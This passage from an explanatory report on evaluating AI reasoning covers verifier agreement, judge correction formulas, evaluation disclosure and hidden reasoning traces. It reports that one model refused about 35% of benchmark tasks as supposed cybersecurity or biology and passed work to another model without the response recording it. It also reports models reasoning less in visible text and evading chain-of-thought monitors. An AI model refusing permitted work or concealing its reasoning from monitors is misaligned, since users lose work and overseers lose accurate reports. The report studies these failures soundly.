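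| Language model judge | The judge found the answer convincing | Mistakes that the judge would make itself |
| Person | The reader found no serious error | Subtle errors, especially in long solutions |

SWE-bench Verified uses unit tests to check whether a model has fixed real software problems. *SWE-Proof* (2026) describes an audit that overturned 26.8% of the fixes it examined, all of which had passed every test. An auditor wrote new tests, which counted only if the model's fix failed them and the reference fix passed. Some of the overturned fixes may have differed from the reference only on behaviour that the problem description left open, but the original tests clearly missed a lot. *SWE-ABS* (2026) names two causes: tests that never run the affected code, and tests that run it but accept behaviour that only looks right.

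Tests can be much more reliable on smaller problems. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), reviewers rejected only four (1.85%) of 216 programming exercise fixes that passed the tests but differed from the reference.

A proof checker has no such gaps in coverage, but it can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the original problem may be faulty, or the formal version may not match it. Translation errors are easy to make. For example, *Formal Conjectures* (2026) points out that subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0.

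Other errors make a problem easier. If the original requires the smallest number with some property, but the formal version requires only a number with that property, a valid proof can leave out the hard part, which is showing that no smaller number works. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found such simplified statements in a widely used test, where a model that proves the easier version still gets full credit.

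The same problem arises when a tester uses Lean to check one step of a written proof. A strong automatic prover may prove the step's conclusion in a different way and miss the mistake in the text. *FaithSieve* (2026) therefore counts a Lean result as strong evidence only if the formal claim covers the same step and has the same meaning.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of verifier agreement is raw agreement, the share of items on which two verifiers give the same verdict. Suppose verifiers A and B mark the same 200 answers:

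| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| A rejects | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The two verifiers agree on 170 answers, or 85%. Each accepts 90% of answers, so they would agree on about 82% even if they marked at random. Both would accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of answers, and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%.

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the verifiers achieve:

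kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only 0.17, because each verifier in the table rejects 20 answers but they have only five rejections in common. This overlap matters because testers mostly use verifiers to find bad answers.

Kappa also depends on the share of answers that are right. Suppose two verifiers each correctly judge 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent. They agree on 90.5% of answers on any test. If half the answers are right, kappa is 0.81, but if 95% are right, it is 0.45. The verifiers are equally accurate in both cases, so good verifiers can have a low kappa on an easy test. A report should give the full two-by-two table, or at least each verifier's acceptance rate, alongside kappa.

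### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose three verifiers give yes-or-no verdicts, each is right 80% of the time, and the tester accepts the majority verdict. If their errors are independent, the majority is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 51.2%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%), which totals 89.6%. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single verifier.

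| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 89.6% | 80% |
| All three agree | 52% | 100% |
| Verdict is right when all three agree | 98.5% | 80% |
| Kappa for any two, if half the answers are right | 0.36 | 1 |

The verifiers with perfect kappa make the worse panel. High agreement can mean that verifiers are accurate or that they are near-copies of each other. A tester needs some items with known answers to tell which.

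Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used existing leaderboard data to count how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. This avoids counting agreement that comes only from both models being accurate. Across 71 models on a HELM leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

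Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. That is worrying because testers would naturally choose the most accurate models as judges.

Some of this similarity probably comes from the questions. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, so people also choose the same wrong answer more often than they would at random. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer are counted as sharing an error, and such questions make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent mistakes. These effects probably don't explain all of the similarity, but they mean that the comparison with random choice overstates how alike the models are.

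Shared errors bias model judges in a predictable direction. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each judge overrated weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and underrated stronger models, because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. Some judges' scores were especially inflated for models from their own company.

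### Nine judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much shared errors weaken a panel. Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the right answer.

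For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, called phi. It is 0 if one judge's errors are unrelated to the other's and 1 if they always err on the same items. The average phi then gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × average phi)

With *k* = 9 judges and an average phi of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding judges of the same kind would barely help, because the equivalent number of votes can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

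The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. On three other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although a tester would need labelled items to know which member was best.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly reduced the similarity of their errors. The average phi was 0.39 for pairs from different companies and about 0.44 for pairs from the same one. The most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

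The main test probably exaggerates how bad the panel was. Its items came from a collection chosen for studying human disagreement, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't share. But on a set of preference questions with firmer answers, nine judges were still worth only 1.99 votes. None of the nine is among the leading models of late 2026. Kim and colleagues' finding about accurate models gives some reason to expect that newer judges share at least as many errors, but it doesn't establish that they do.

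### Correcting a pass rate

A tester can use an imperfect judge to estimate how many answers are right, as long as the judge's error rates are known. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate is then

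pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good answers, rejects 80% of bad ones, and passes 76% of all answers. The true rate is (0.76 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.56 / 0.75, or about 75%. The correction is small here because the good answers that the judge rejects nearly cancel the bad ones that it accepts. At other true rates they don't cancel:

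| True rate | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|
| 30% | 42.5% |
| 50% | 57.5% |
| 75% | 76.3% |
| 80% | 80.0% |
| 95% | 91.3% |

This judge overestimates the accuracy of models below 80% and underestimates the accuracy of models above it, so it also shrinks the measured gaps between models. A real gap of 20 points appears as 15.

The tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a sample that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Suppose the judge marks 1,000 answers, and experts have labelled 100 good answers and 100 bad ones. By Lee and colleagues' basic formula, the corrected 75% has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points. The margin on the uncorrected 76% would be under 3 points, but only because it ignores the judge's errors. Even if the judge marked a million answers, the margin on the corrected figure would still be about 5 points, so it is better to spend money on more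 expert labels.

The correction can badly distort a comparison between two models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested it on biology questions with known answers. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. After a correction that used the same error rates for both models, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind.

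This happened because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as *J*, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Here it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. When the correction uses the same judge error rates for both models, it divides the gap between their pass rates by *J*, and −12.7 divided by 0.38 is about −33. This division also enlarged the part of the gap that came from the judge's bias between the models.

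Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to show which model was better. A better method starts with the share of right answers in each model's own labelled sample, then adjusts it using the difference between the judge's pass rates on the whole test and on that sample. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is weaker. This method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

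A report that relies on a model judge should therefore give the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model it compares, with intervals, and the size of the labelled sample. If *J* is close to zero, no correction will make the comparison reliable.

The experts' labels may also contain mistakes, in which case the measured error rates describe how often the judge disagrees with the experts, which may differ from how often it is wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that a tester who knows the experts' error rates can correct for the labels' mistakes too, if the experts and the judge err independently. Their errors may not be independent if both tend to trust a fluent answer.

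### An audit of four checks

*LatentWeave*, which describes a method for improving a model's answers to questions about images, includes a useful example of how to report on verifiers. The method scores each candidate answer with four yes-or-no checks by a model. The researchers compared each check with gold judgments on 400 items:

| Check | Agreement with gold (95% interval) | AUROC | ECE | Correlation with length | Score gain for same family |
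|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer is correct | 0.91 (0.88–0.94) | 0.89 | 0.06 | +0.07 | +1.1 |
| Reasoning is consistent | 0.77 (0.73–0.81) | 0.73 | 0.12 | +0.21 | +2.4 |
| Answer is complete | 0.75 (0.71–0.79) | 0.70 | 0.13 | +0.34 | +2.9 |
| Question is understood | 0.80 (0.76–0.84) | 0.75 | 0.11 | +0.16 | +3.6 |

The last two columns report tests for bias. All four checks tended to give higher scores to longer answers and to answers from models in the judge's own family. The length correlation for completeness may be partly legitimate, since a complete answer often takes more words, but the preference for the judge's own family is harder to justify.

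The check on the final answer was much more reliable than the check on the reasoning. However, the AUROC column measures how well each check predicts whether the final answer was right. A low AUROC is a weakness in the final-answer check but not necessarily in the others, because an answer can be complete and still be wrong.

The audit would be more useful if it split agreement into sensitivity and specificity. If 77% of the items had sound reasoning, a check that accepted everything would also agree with the gold judgments 77% of the time. Without the split, readers can't rule this out or correct a pass rate for the check's errors.

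*LatentWeave* also adjusts the model's internal state until its answers score better on the checks. Answers optimised this way may benefit more from a check's weaknesses than ordinary answers do, so a tester should audit the checks on the optimised answers too.

### People disagree too

All of these corrections treat human judgment as the standard. People agree well about answers but less well about reasoning. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level proofs, several graders marked the same solutions to 18 questions. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 66.7% on whether the logic was faulty. On an overall scale from 0 to 3, they gave the same grade 56.2% of the time and were within one point 89.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40. The benchmark's usual graders were probably more consistent, because each marked questions in their own specialism.

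Reviewers can still disagree when they share a detailed marking scheme. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), two reviewers used the same scheme to mark 171 answers from college quizzes and gave the same score only about 45% of the time.

*The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) reports the most extreme disagreement. Raters scored from 1 to 5 how faithfully a piece of reasoning reflected the evidence supplied with it, which is different from whether the reasoning reflects what led to the answer. Three raters of 200 English items agreed 22.2% of the time, compared with 21.7% expected by chance. Ten raters of 30 Korean items also agreed barely more often than expected by chance, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.018.

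Two people rated both sets, and their average scores moved in opposite directions, by 0.8 and 1.4 points. The language, subject and items all changed between the sets, so these shifts don't show that anyone would rate the same item differently a second time, although Shin takes them as evidence that individual raters are unstable. The raters also had no specialist training. The low kappa between raters is harder to dismiss, and a tester who gets one that low should rewrite the instructions or train the raters before using their scores to judge anything else.

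A verifier's average score is more dependable than its single verdicts because some of the errors cancel. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes an automatic proof grader whose average scores for 14 models correlated with human grades at 0.96 and 0.93 on two sets of problems. A grader can rank models well and still misgrade many individual proofs, and the paper recommends that people check individual grades.

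### Combining weak verifiers

Testers who have several imperfect verifiers must choose a rule for combining them. Suppose three independent judges each have the error rates from the earlier example, and they mark 750 good answers and 250 bad ones:

| Rule for accepting an answer | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge accepts | 713 | 50 |
| At least two of three accept | 745 | 26 |
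| All three accept | 643 | 2 |

Requiring all three judges to agree makes an accepted answer very likely to be good but rejects more good answers. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found the same trade-off with real judges, and found that the best cheap open models matched leading models on pass-or-fail agreement at 1% to 10% of the cost. If the three judges in the table made identical errors, there would be no trade-off, and every row would read 713 and 50.

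Giving better verifiers more weight can help select right answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) introduces a method called Weaver and compares weighted with unweighted combinations of 33 verifiers. When researchers used known answers to set the weights, the weighted combination chose right answers up to 11.2 percentage points more often than a plain average.

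Weaver needs few known answers. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) explains that it estimates each verifier's error rates largely from voting patterns and gives more weight to verifiers whose votes are consistent with the others'. This assumes that the verifiers are diverse, because if most of them share a mistake, a verifier that avoids it looks unreliable.

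That may be what happened when Kohli tried an older method of the same kind on the nine judges. It scored 70.7%, below the simple majority's 72.0%. Across all four sets of questions, the reliable weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent judges would have achieved. The nine judges also had similar error rates, between 28% and 36%, so there were no very bad ones to discount. Weighting probably helps most when verifiers differ widely in quality.

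A vote among several answers from one model has the same weakness, and also depends on a program that determines which answers are equivalent. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that voting got much worse as that program made more errors. If the program treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different, for instance, it splits the votes for a right answer. Their trained verifier uses the model's internal representations of all the answers together, and it improved the choice among 64 answers by up to 6% over strong alternatives.

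Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, trained a verifier to compare two solutions and rate each from 0 to 10. The verifier can give both solutions a low rating even when they reach the same wrong answer, whereas a vote would count the matching answers as agreement.

### When disagreement is a warning

Disagreement between two verifiers is often more informative about a single answer than agreement is. If they give opposite verdicts on the same yes-or-no question, at least one is wrong, whereas both could be wrong when they agree.

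Kohli's nine judges were right 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous, but when any of them disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. A person who reviewed only the disputed items would have found about 251 of the panel's 280 errors. But 681 of the 1,000 items were disputed, so that person would still have had to check about two-thirds of them. Reviewing only disputed items saves more work on tests where disputes are rarer.

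Disagreement between different *kinds* of verifier also suggests what to look for. If the answer matches the key but a judge rejects the steps, the model may have reached 15 km/h by averaging the cyclist's speeds. Both verdicts can be right, because one concerns the answer and the other concerns the steps. If several judges accept a derivation but its answer doesn't match the key, the key may be wrong, or the program may have failed to recognise another way of writing the answer. If a proof checker accepts a proof but a reader says it doesn't solve the problem, the formal statement is the first thing to check.

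None of these warnings appears when every verifier makes the same mistake, so an expert should also check a small random sample of the answers that all the verifiers agreed on.

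## What must be disclosed for others to check a report?

An expert can check a sample of a model's answers only if the tester has kept them and will share them. Checking the other measures requires more information about both the evaluation and the model. The tester has the evaluation's prompts, outputs, settings and scoring rules, the number of attempts, and any items left out, and can usually publish all of this. The information needed about the model is mainly its training data, its full reasoning traces and the probabilities it gives to possible answers, and often only the developer has these.

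Openness about a model is separate from openness about its evaluation. The HELM team published every prompt and reply for commercial models whose developers had disclosed little about how they built them. A company can let anyone download its model without explaining how it measured the score it announced.

### What each gap hides

| Missing item | What others can't check without it |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Whether two models faced the same task, and whether reworded questions kept their meaning |
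| Outputs | Whether the grader marked answers correctly, and how often verifiers agree |
| Settings, such as model version and reasoning effort | Accuracy and consistency, because nobody can rerun the test under the same conditions |
| Scoring rules and answer key | Accuracy, and calibration error, which depends on the binning rule |
| Number of attempts | Whether a score is accuracy, pass@k or pass^k |
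| Excluded items | The denominator of every score |
| Training data | Whether the model had already seen the questions |
| Reasoning traces | Step validity and faithfulness |
| Confidence values | Calibration and discrimination |

How a tester counts attempts can greatly change a score, as the erratic model's pass@4 and pass^4 showed. Excluding some questions can change it too. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and refuses 10, its accuracy is 70%, or 78% if the tester drops the refusals.

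Refusals can be far more common than that. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a run of Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, in which Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and handed them to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. A separate log entry recorded the switch, but the response did not, so a tester who kept only the responses would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. The evaluators therefore compared models both on the tasks Fable 5 finished alone and on the tasks where Opus 4.8 helped.

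HELM Lite dropped calibration because many developers don't provide token probabilities. A tester can instead prompt the model for its confidence in each answer, but others can check the result only if the tester publishes the wording of that prompt and the confidence given for each answer.

Even if a report discloses every setting, a rerun may not give the same outputs. Outputs can vary at temperature 0, partly because of how a provider groups requests, and providers may serve compressed versions of the same model. The original outputs are therefore the most valuable thing to publish, because anyone can regrade them with a better answer key, even after the developer has withdrawn the model.

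### Two MMLU scores for one model

When Google launched its Gemini models, it compared Gemini Ultra's 90.04% on MMLU with a score for OpenAI's GPT-4. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, Stanford, 2024) points out that the two models had used different methods. GPT-4 had used the standard method, answering after seeing five solved examples. Gemini Ultra had used "chain-of-thought with uncertainty routing". With this method, the model writes many reasoning traces for each question and gives the most common answer if enough of them agree. Otherwise, it gives its single most likely answer.

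With the standard method, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. Both Gemini scores are correct, but one applies to a user who pays for many traces per question and the other to a user who pays for a single answer. The comparison was flawed, and readers could detect this only because they knew which method Google had used and what the model scored without it.

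Undisclosed prompts make such differences much harder to explain. Google reported 71.8% for the smaller Gemini Pro, an outside group got 65.2%, and Mai and Liang got 70.0%. Many developers did not publish enough of their prompts for others to recreate them, and OpenAI and Google had tested versions of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 that outsiders could not use.

Mai and Liang reran MMLU on 25 models, giving every model the same five examples in each of the 57 subjects. Their scores differed from the developers' by up to 5.0 percentage points. All eight models without downloadable weights scored lower than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average. The 17 downloadable models scored 0.5 points higher on average.

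HELM's prompt may have suited some closed models badly, so its results do not establish that companies exaggerate when nobody can check them. Claude 3 tended to answer in full sentences when the grader required a single letter, so the team added an instruction for it. The team also had to reformat the prompts for Claude 2 to fit Anthropic's interface. Mai and Liang disclosed both changes and published every prompt and prediction, so readers can look for correct Claude answers that the grader rejected.

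Publishing the configuration also helps others check a report. Stanford CRFM's *Reproducing Leaderboards* lists the files and settings for rerunning each HELM leaderboard, including details that a summary would probably omit. For example, a later version of the original benchmark used one set of solved examples instead of three.

### A published result, repaired

HELM's Arabic leaderboard shows how disclosure helps when an evaluation contains an error. Two of its seven tests, ArabicMMLU and MadinahQA, include questions about a passage of text. A bug left the passages out, so models had to answer these questions without them. In an erratum of 3 June 2026, Stanford CRFM described the bug, linked to the relevant code changes, and said that version 2.0.0 of the leaderboard fixed it and that some scores changed slightly as a result.

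Anyone who read the published requests could have seen that the passages were missing. Readers could not have learned this from the scores alone, because a model can score low on a reading question either by misunderstanding the passage or by never receiving it.

Stanford produced the leaderboard with the company Arabic.AI, whose own model had the highest average and came first on six of the seven tests, including MadinahQA. Nothing suggests that the bug favoured that model, because every model lost the same passages. But readers have more reason to want the raw data, so that they can check the result, when a company that helped produce a leaderboard also comes first on it.

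The repair is incomplete because the results in the original announcement still come from version 1.0.0, and the erratum doesn't list which scores changed or by how much. Readers have to compare the two versions themselves. A short table of old and new scores beside the original results would have been better.

### Does the test measure reasoning?

A tester can disclose everything about a run and still leave readers unsure what the score means. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of how well benchmarks support the claims researchers base on them. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, screening by a language model cut them to 522, and the reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

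Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Many benchmarks used convenience samples, which are made up of questions that were easy to get. 12.3% used only convenience samples, while 17.1% used random sampling for at least some items.

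These percentages are approximate. Most papers had one main reviewer, and in the 46 papers that were reviewed twice, chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Still, the share of papers using statistics is so low that moderate errors in how reviewers classified them would not change the conclusion.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

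1. Define what the benchmark measures and what it leaves out.
2. Measure only that. A demand for an unusual output format, for example, also tests whether the model can follow the format.
3. Choose representative items. AIME's writers pick numbers that suit work without a calculator, so its scores may not predict performance on larger numbers.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data, and compare scores on the old and new versions.
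5. Prepare for contamination by testing for it and holding some items back.
6. Report the sample size and the uncertainty in every main score.
7. Analyse the errors, and check whether they come from the ability in question or from something else.
8. Explain why these tasks and metrics are a good measure of the ability.

They apply the list to GSM8K and judge it generally valid as a test of school mathematics. But the benchmark has no error analysis, and they want more clarity when people treat its scores as evidence of general logical reasoning. The distinction between school mathematics and general reasoning matters most for accuracy, because a reader can rerun GSM8K perfectly and still draw too broad a conclusion from the result.

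### What the leading laboratories publish

Developers usually release a major model with a system card, a long document that describes their tests and safety decisions. These cards now cover much more than accuracy, but the extra material is mostly about safety.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on hallucinations, alignment and "monitorability", which is how well someone can identify what a model is doing, for instance by reading its traces. The monitorability chapter is 28 pages long and includes an outside evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. The robustness chapter covers attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, which is different from whether the model gives the same answer to a reworded question. None of the headings in the first nine chapters mentions calibration or consistency across repeated runs.

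Test settings can differ within one document. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning effort, because most people use the model that way, and capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. Both choices are reasonable, but the two sets of scores were measured under different conditions, and readers could not have known this without the explanation.

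Anthropic's cards show how easily such details go wrong. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the reasoning effort at which Fable 5 had done best on one test from "max" to "high", and replaced "Mythos" with "Fable" on several figures. It also renamed an internal version of a capability index in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview so that readers would not confuse it with the public leaderboard. These errors are small, but each would have misled someone trying to reproduce a result. Dated change logs, like those in these cards and in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), let readers know which version of a claim they are quoting.

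A tester also has to say which product answered the questions, because two products can be the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that this is still true of Fable and Mythos in version 5.2.

The broadest survey of disclosure about models is an annual index that scores companies on 100 indicators. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 13 companies scored an average of 41, down 17 points from a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

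The drop overstates how much more secretive companies became, because the team made several indicators harder to satisfy and added four companies with low scores. Without those four, the average would have been about 50. Some companies did disclose less, though, and only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

Companies that released their models' weights did not always score high either. DeepSeek got 32 and Alibaba 26. The index is somewhat out of date, since Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 among the models behind the scores. Because the index covers everything from training data to effects on society, a high total doesn't mean outsiders can check a company's reasoning scores.

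### Guidance and templates in 2026

Official bodies have started to describe what a tester should record. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft on automated benchmarks and asked for comments (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). Researchers at Princeton replied with their findings on the reliability of agents (Princeton University, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, 2026). In a companion document, NIST used results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to demonstrate statistical methods that often estimate uncertainty more precisely than current ones.

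The most practical list comes from a group of nine countries and the European Union, in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The Network wants evaluators to:

- keep full logs of the model's work and of any language model judge's verdicts
- record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code, the prompt templates and the scoring rules
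- report the reasoning effort, the number of trials and the uncertainty in the results
- compare automatic verdicts with human ones on a representative sample
- tune prompts on one set of items and report results on another
- record the settings they tried and discarded.

The last two items make it harder to publish only the best of many attempts unnoticed. The Network recommends that evaluators keep full logs, which helps them and any later auditor, but it does not require them to publish the logs. The document is also voluntary. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further in principle, because it requires model evaluations to be demonstrably reproducible.

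Research groups have produced several reporting templates. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a concise summary meant to improve reproducibility, accessibility and accountability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) introduces VERSIO-AI, a checklist for studies that test an existing model's abilities, and recommends adding it to the existing reporting rules of fields such as medicine. STREAM covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks three developers' reports from spring 2025 against it. All three contained some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of them.

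A much larger audit suggests that most published scores come with very little information. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. They checked whether each result came with the minimum facts needed to rerun the test, which for ordinary benchmarks were just the temperature and maximum output length. At least one of these facts was missing for 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside party both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outside parties supplied 16.6% of these facts on average and the developers supplied none.

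Some of that information may be in the original sources but have been lost when the team gathered results from leaderboards, so 96.5% probably overestimates how much developers never disclosed. It fairly describes what someone using the collected record would find.

Outside confirmation was also rare, as 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. Among 181 sets of scores from more than one organisation, 94 differed by more than the team's 5% threshold, although that threshold ignores sampling error. The share was only 7.2% in a broader count of all pairs with more than one reporting party, so the rate of disagreement is uncertain.

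### Good reasons to withhold

The best reason to keep test questions secret is to prevent contamination. Privacy and safety can also be reasons to withhold material. MedHELM can't publish private patient records, and detailed answers from a test of dangerous biological knowledge could help someone misuse them. Developers also treat training data and methods as trade secrets. That is a weaker reason to withhold evaluation settings, because knowing the temperature or number of attempts helps competitors very little.

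A private test set run by an outside body solves part of the problem. NIST launched such a programme in July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It tests models on data that their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

Private test questions can stop being secret when the tester sends them to the developer's servers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation of Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's data retention rules would have exposed its private questions. The foundation offered to publish results if it could run the test without handing over the questions. A developer who wants independent scores therefore has to agree not to keep the questions, or let the auditor run the model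 somewhere else.

A serious drawback of private questions is that outsiders can't discover a wrong answer in the key, whether the tester is NIST or anyone else. Experts could find the faulty items in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read it. The auditor should therefore have independent experts review the key, publish a sample of the questions, and release the rest once the test is retired. Some of MedHELM's tests are public, some are open to approved researchers, and some are available only to particular organisations, so outsiders can check at least part of it.

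Auditors can also examine things that a company won't publish. Anthropic reported that METR, an outside evaluation organisation, tested Claude Fable 5.1 and got results consistent with Anthropic's own assessment. Outside testing is better than the company's word alone, but readers still have to trust the auditor, and they need to know what access it had and whether the company could veto its conclusions.

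Some disclosure now goes only to governments. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the US administration had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) argues that private disclosure alone can't create public trust. That seems right for reasoning scores, because the hospitals and companies that rely on them don't see what is disclosed privately.

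### When the reasoning trace is hidden

Many developers show users a summary of the reasoning trace, or nothing, instead of the full text. One reason is that a competitor could train its own model on the traces. A better argument is that developers who hide traces are under less pressure to train them to look presentable, and that training could make the traces less faithful.

A summary of a model's trace is a poor substitute for the full trace when checking whether each step is valid. Suppose a model solving the cyclist problem first averages the two speeds to get 15, then divides 60 km by 4 hours and gets 15 again. The summary might include only the division. An expert who marks the summary would find no error and would miss that the model started with a rule that fails on other rides. A summary could also add a mistake that is not in the trace.

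Summaries distort tests of faithfulness too. If a model mentions a planted hint in 40 of 100 traces, but the summary keeps the mention only half the time, an outside tester will measure 20%. Outsiders can't run corruption tests without the full trace. They can still test whether the factor a summary presents as decisive affects the answer, since that requires only the question and the answers.

Developers could give auditors the full traces under an agreement not to publish them. They should also disclose whether they trained on the content of the traces. Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that, as before, it had not trained on the chain of thought.

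Access to the trace helps less if the model does more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), safety researchers say that the model reasons less in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. In the company's tests, models of Astra's class could also evade monitors that read their traces, mostly when testers told them to. OpenAI had seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in unrelated text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

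In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. They studied how well models solve problems without a trace and how well they can control what they write in one. Better base models and some changes in architecture made models better at solving problems without a trace, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase their control over what they write. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

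A developer could therefore report the model's accuracy on the same questions when it writes no reasoning, which would be useful even if the developer released no traces. If accuracy drops from 80% with a trace to 30% without one, the model probably depends heavily on the written steps. If it drops only to 75%, even a complete and flawless trace is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

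## How should the measures be put together in one report?

A tester who has measured accuracy, consistency, calibration and process fidelity can publish a profile, which is a list of separate scores, or combine the scores into one number. That choice can decide which model looks better. Here are two invented models:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 80% |
| pass^4 | 60% | 74% |
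| ECE | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Process-verified accuracy | 62% | 75% |

Model A gives more correct answers, but Model B repeats its successes more reliably, has better-calibrated confidence, and reaches more of its answers through sound reasoning.

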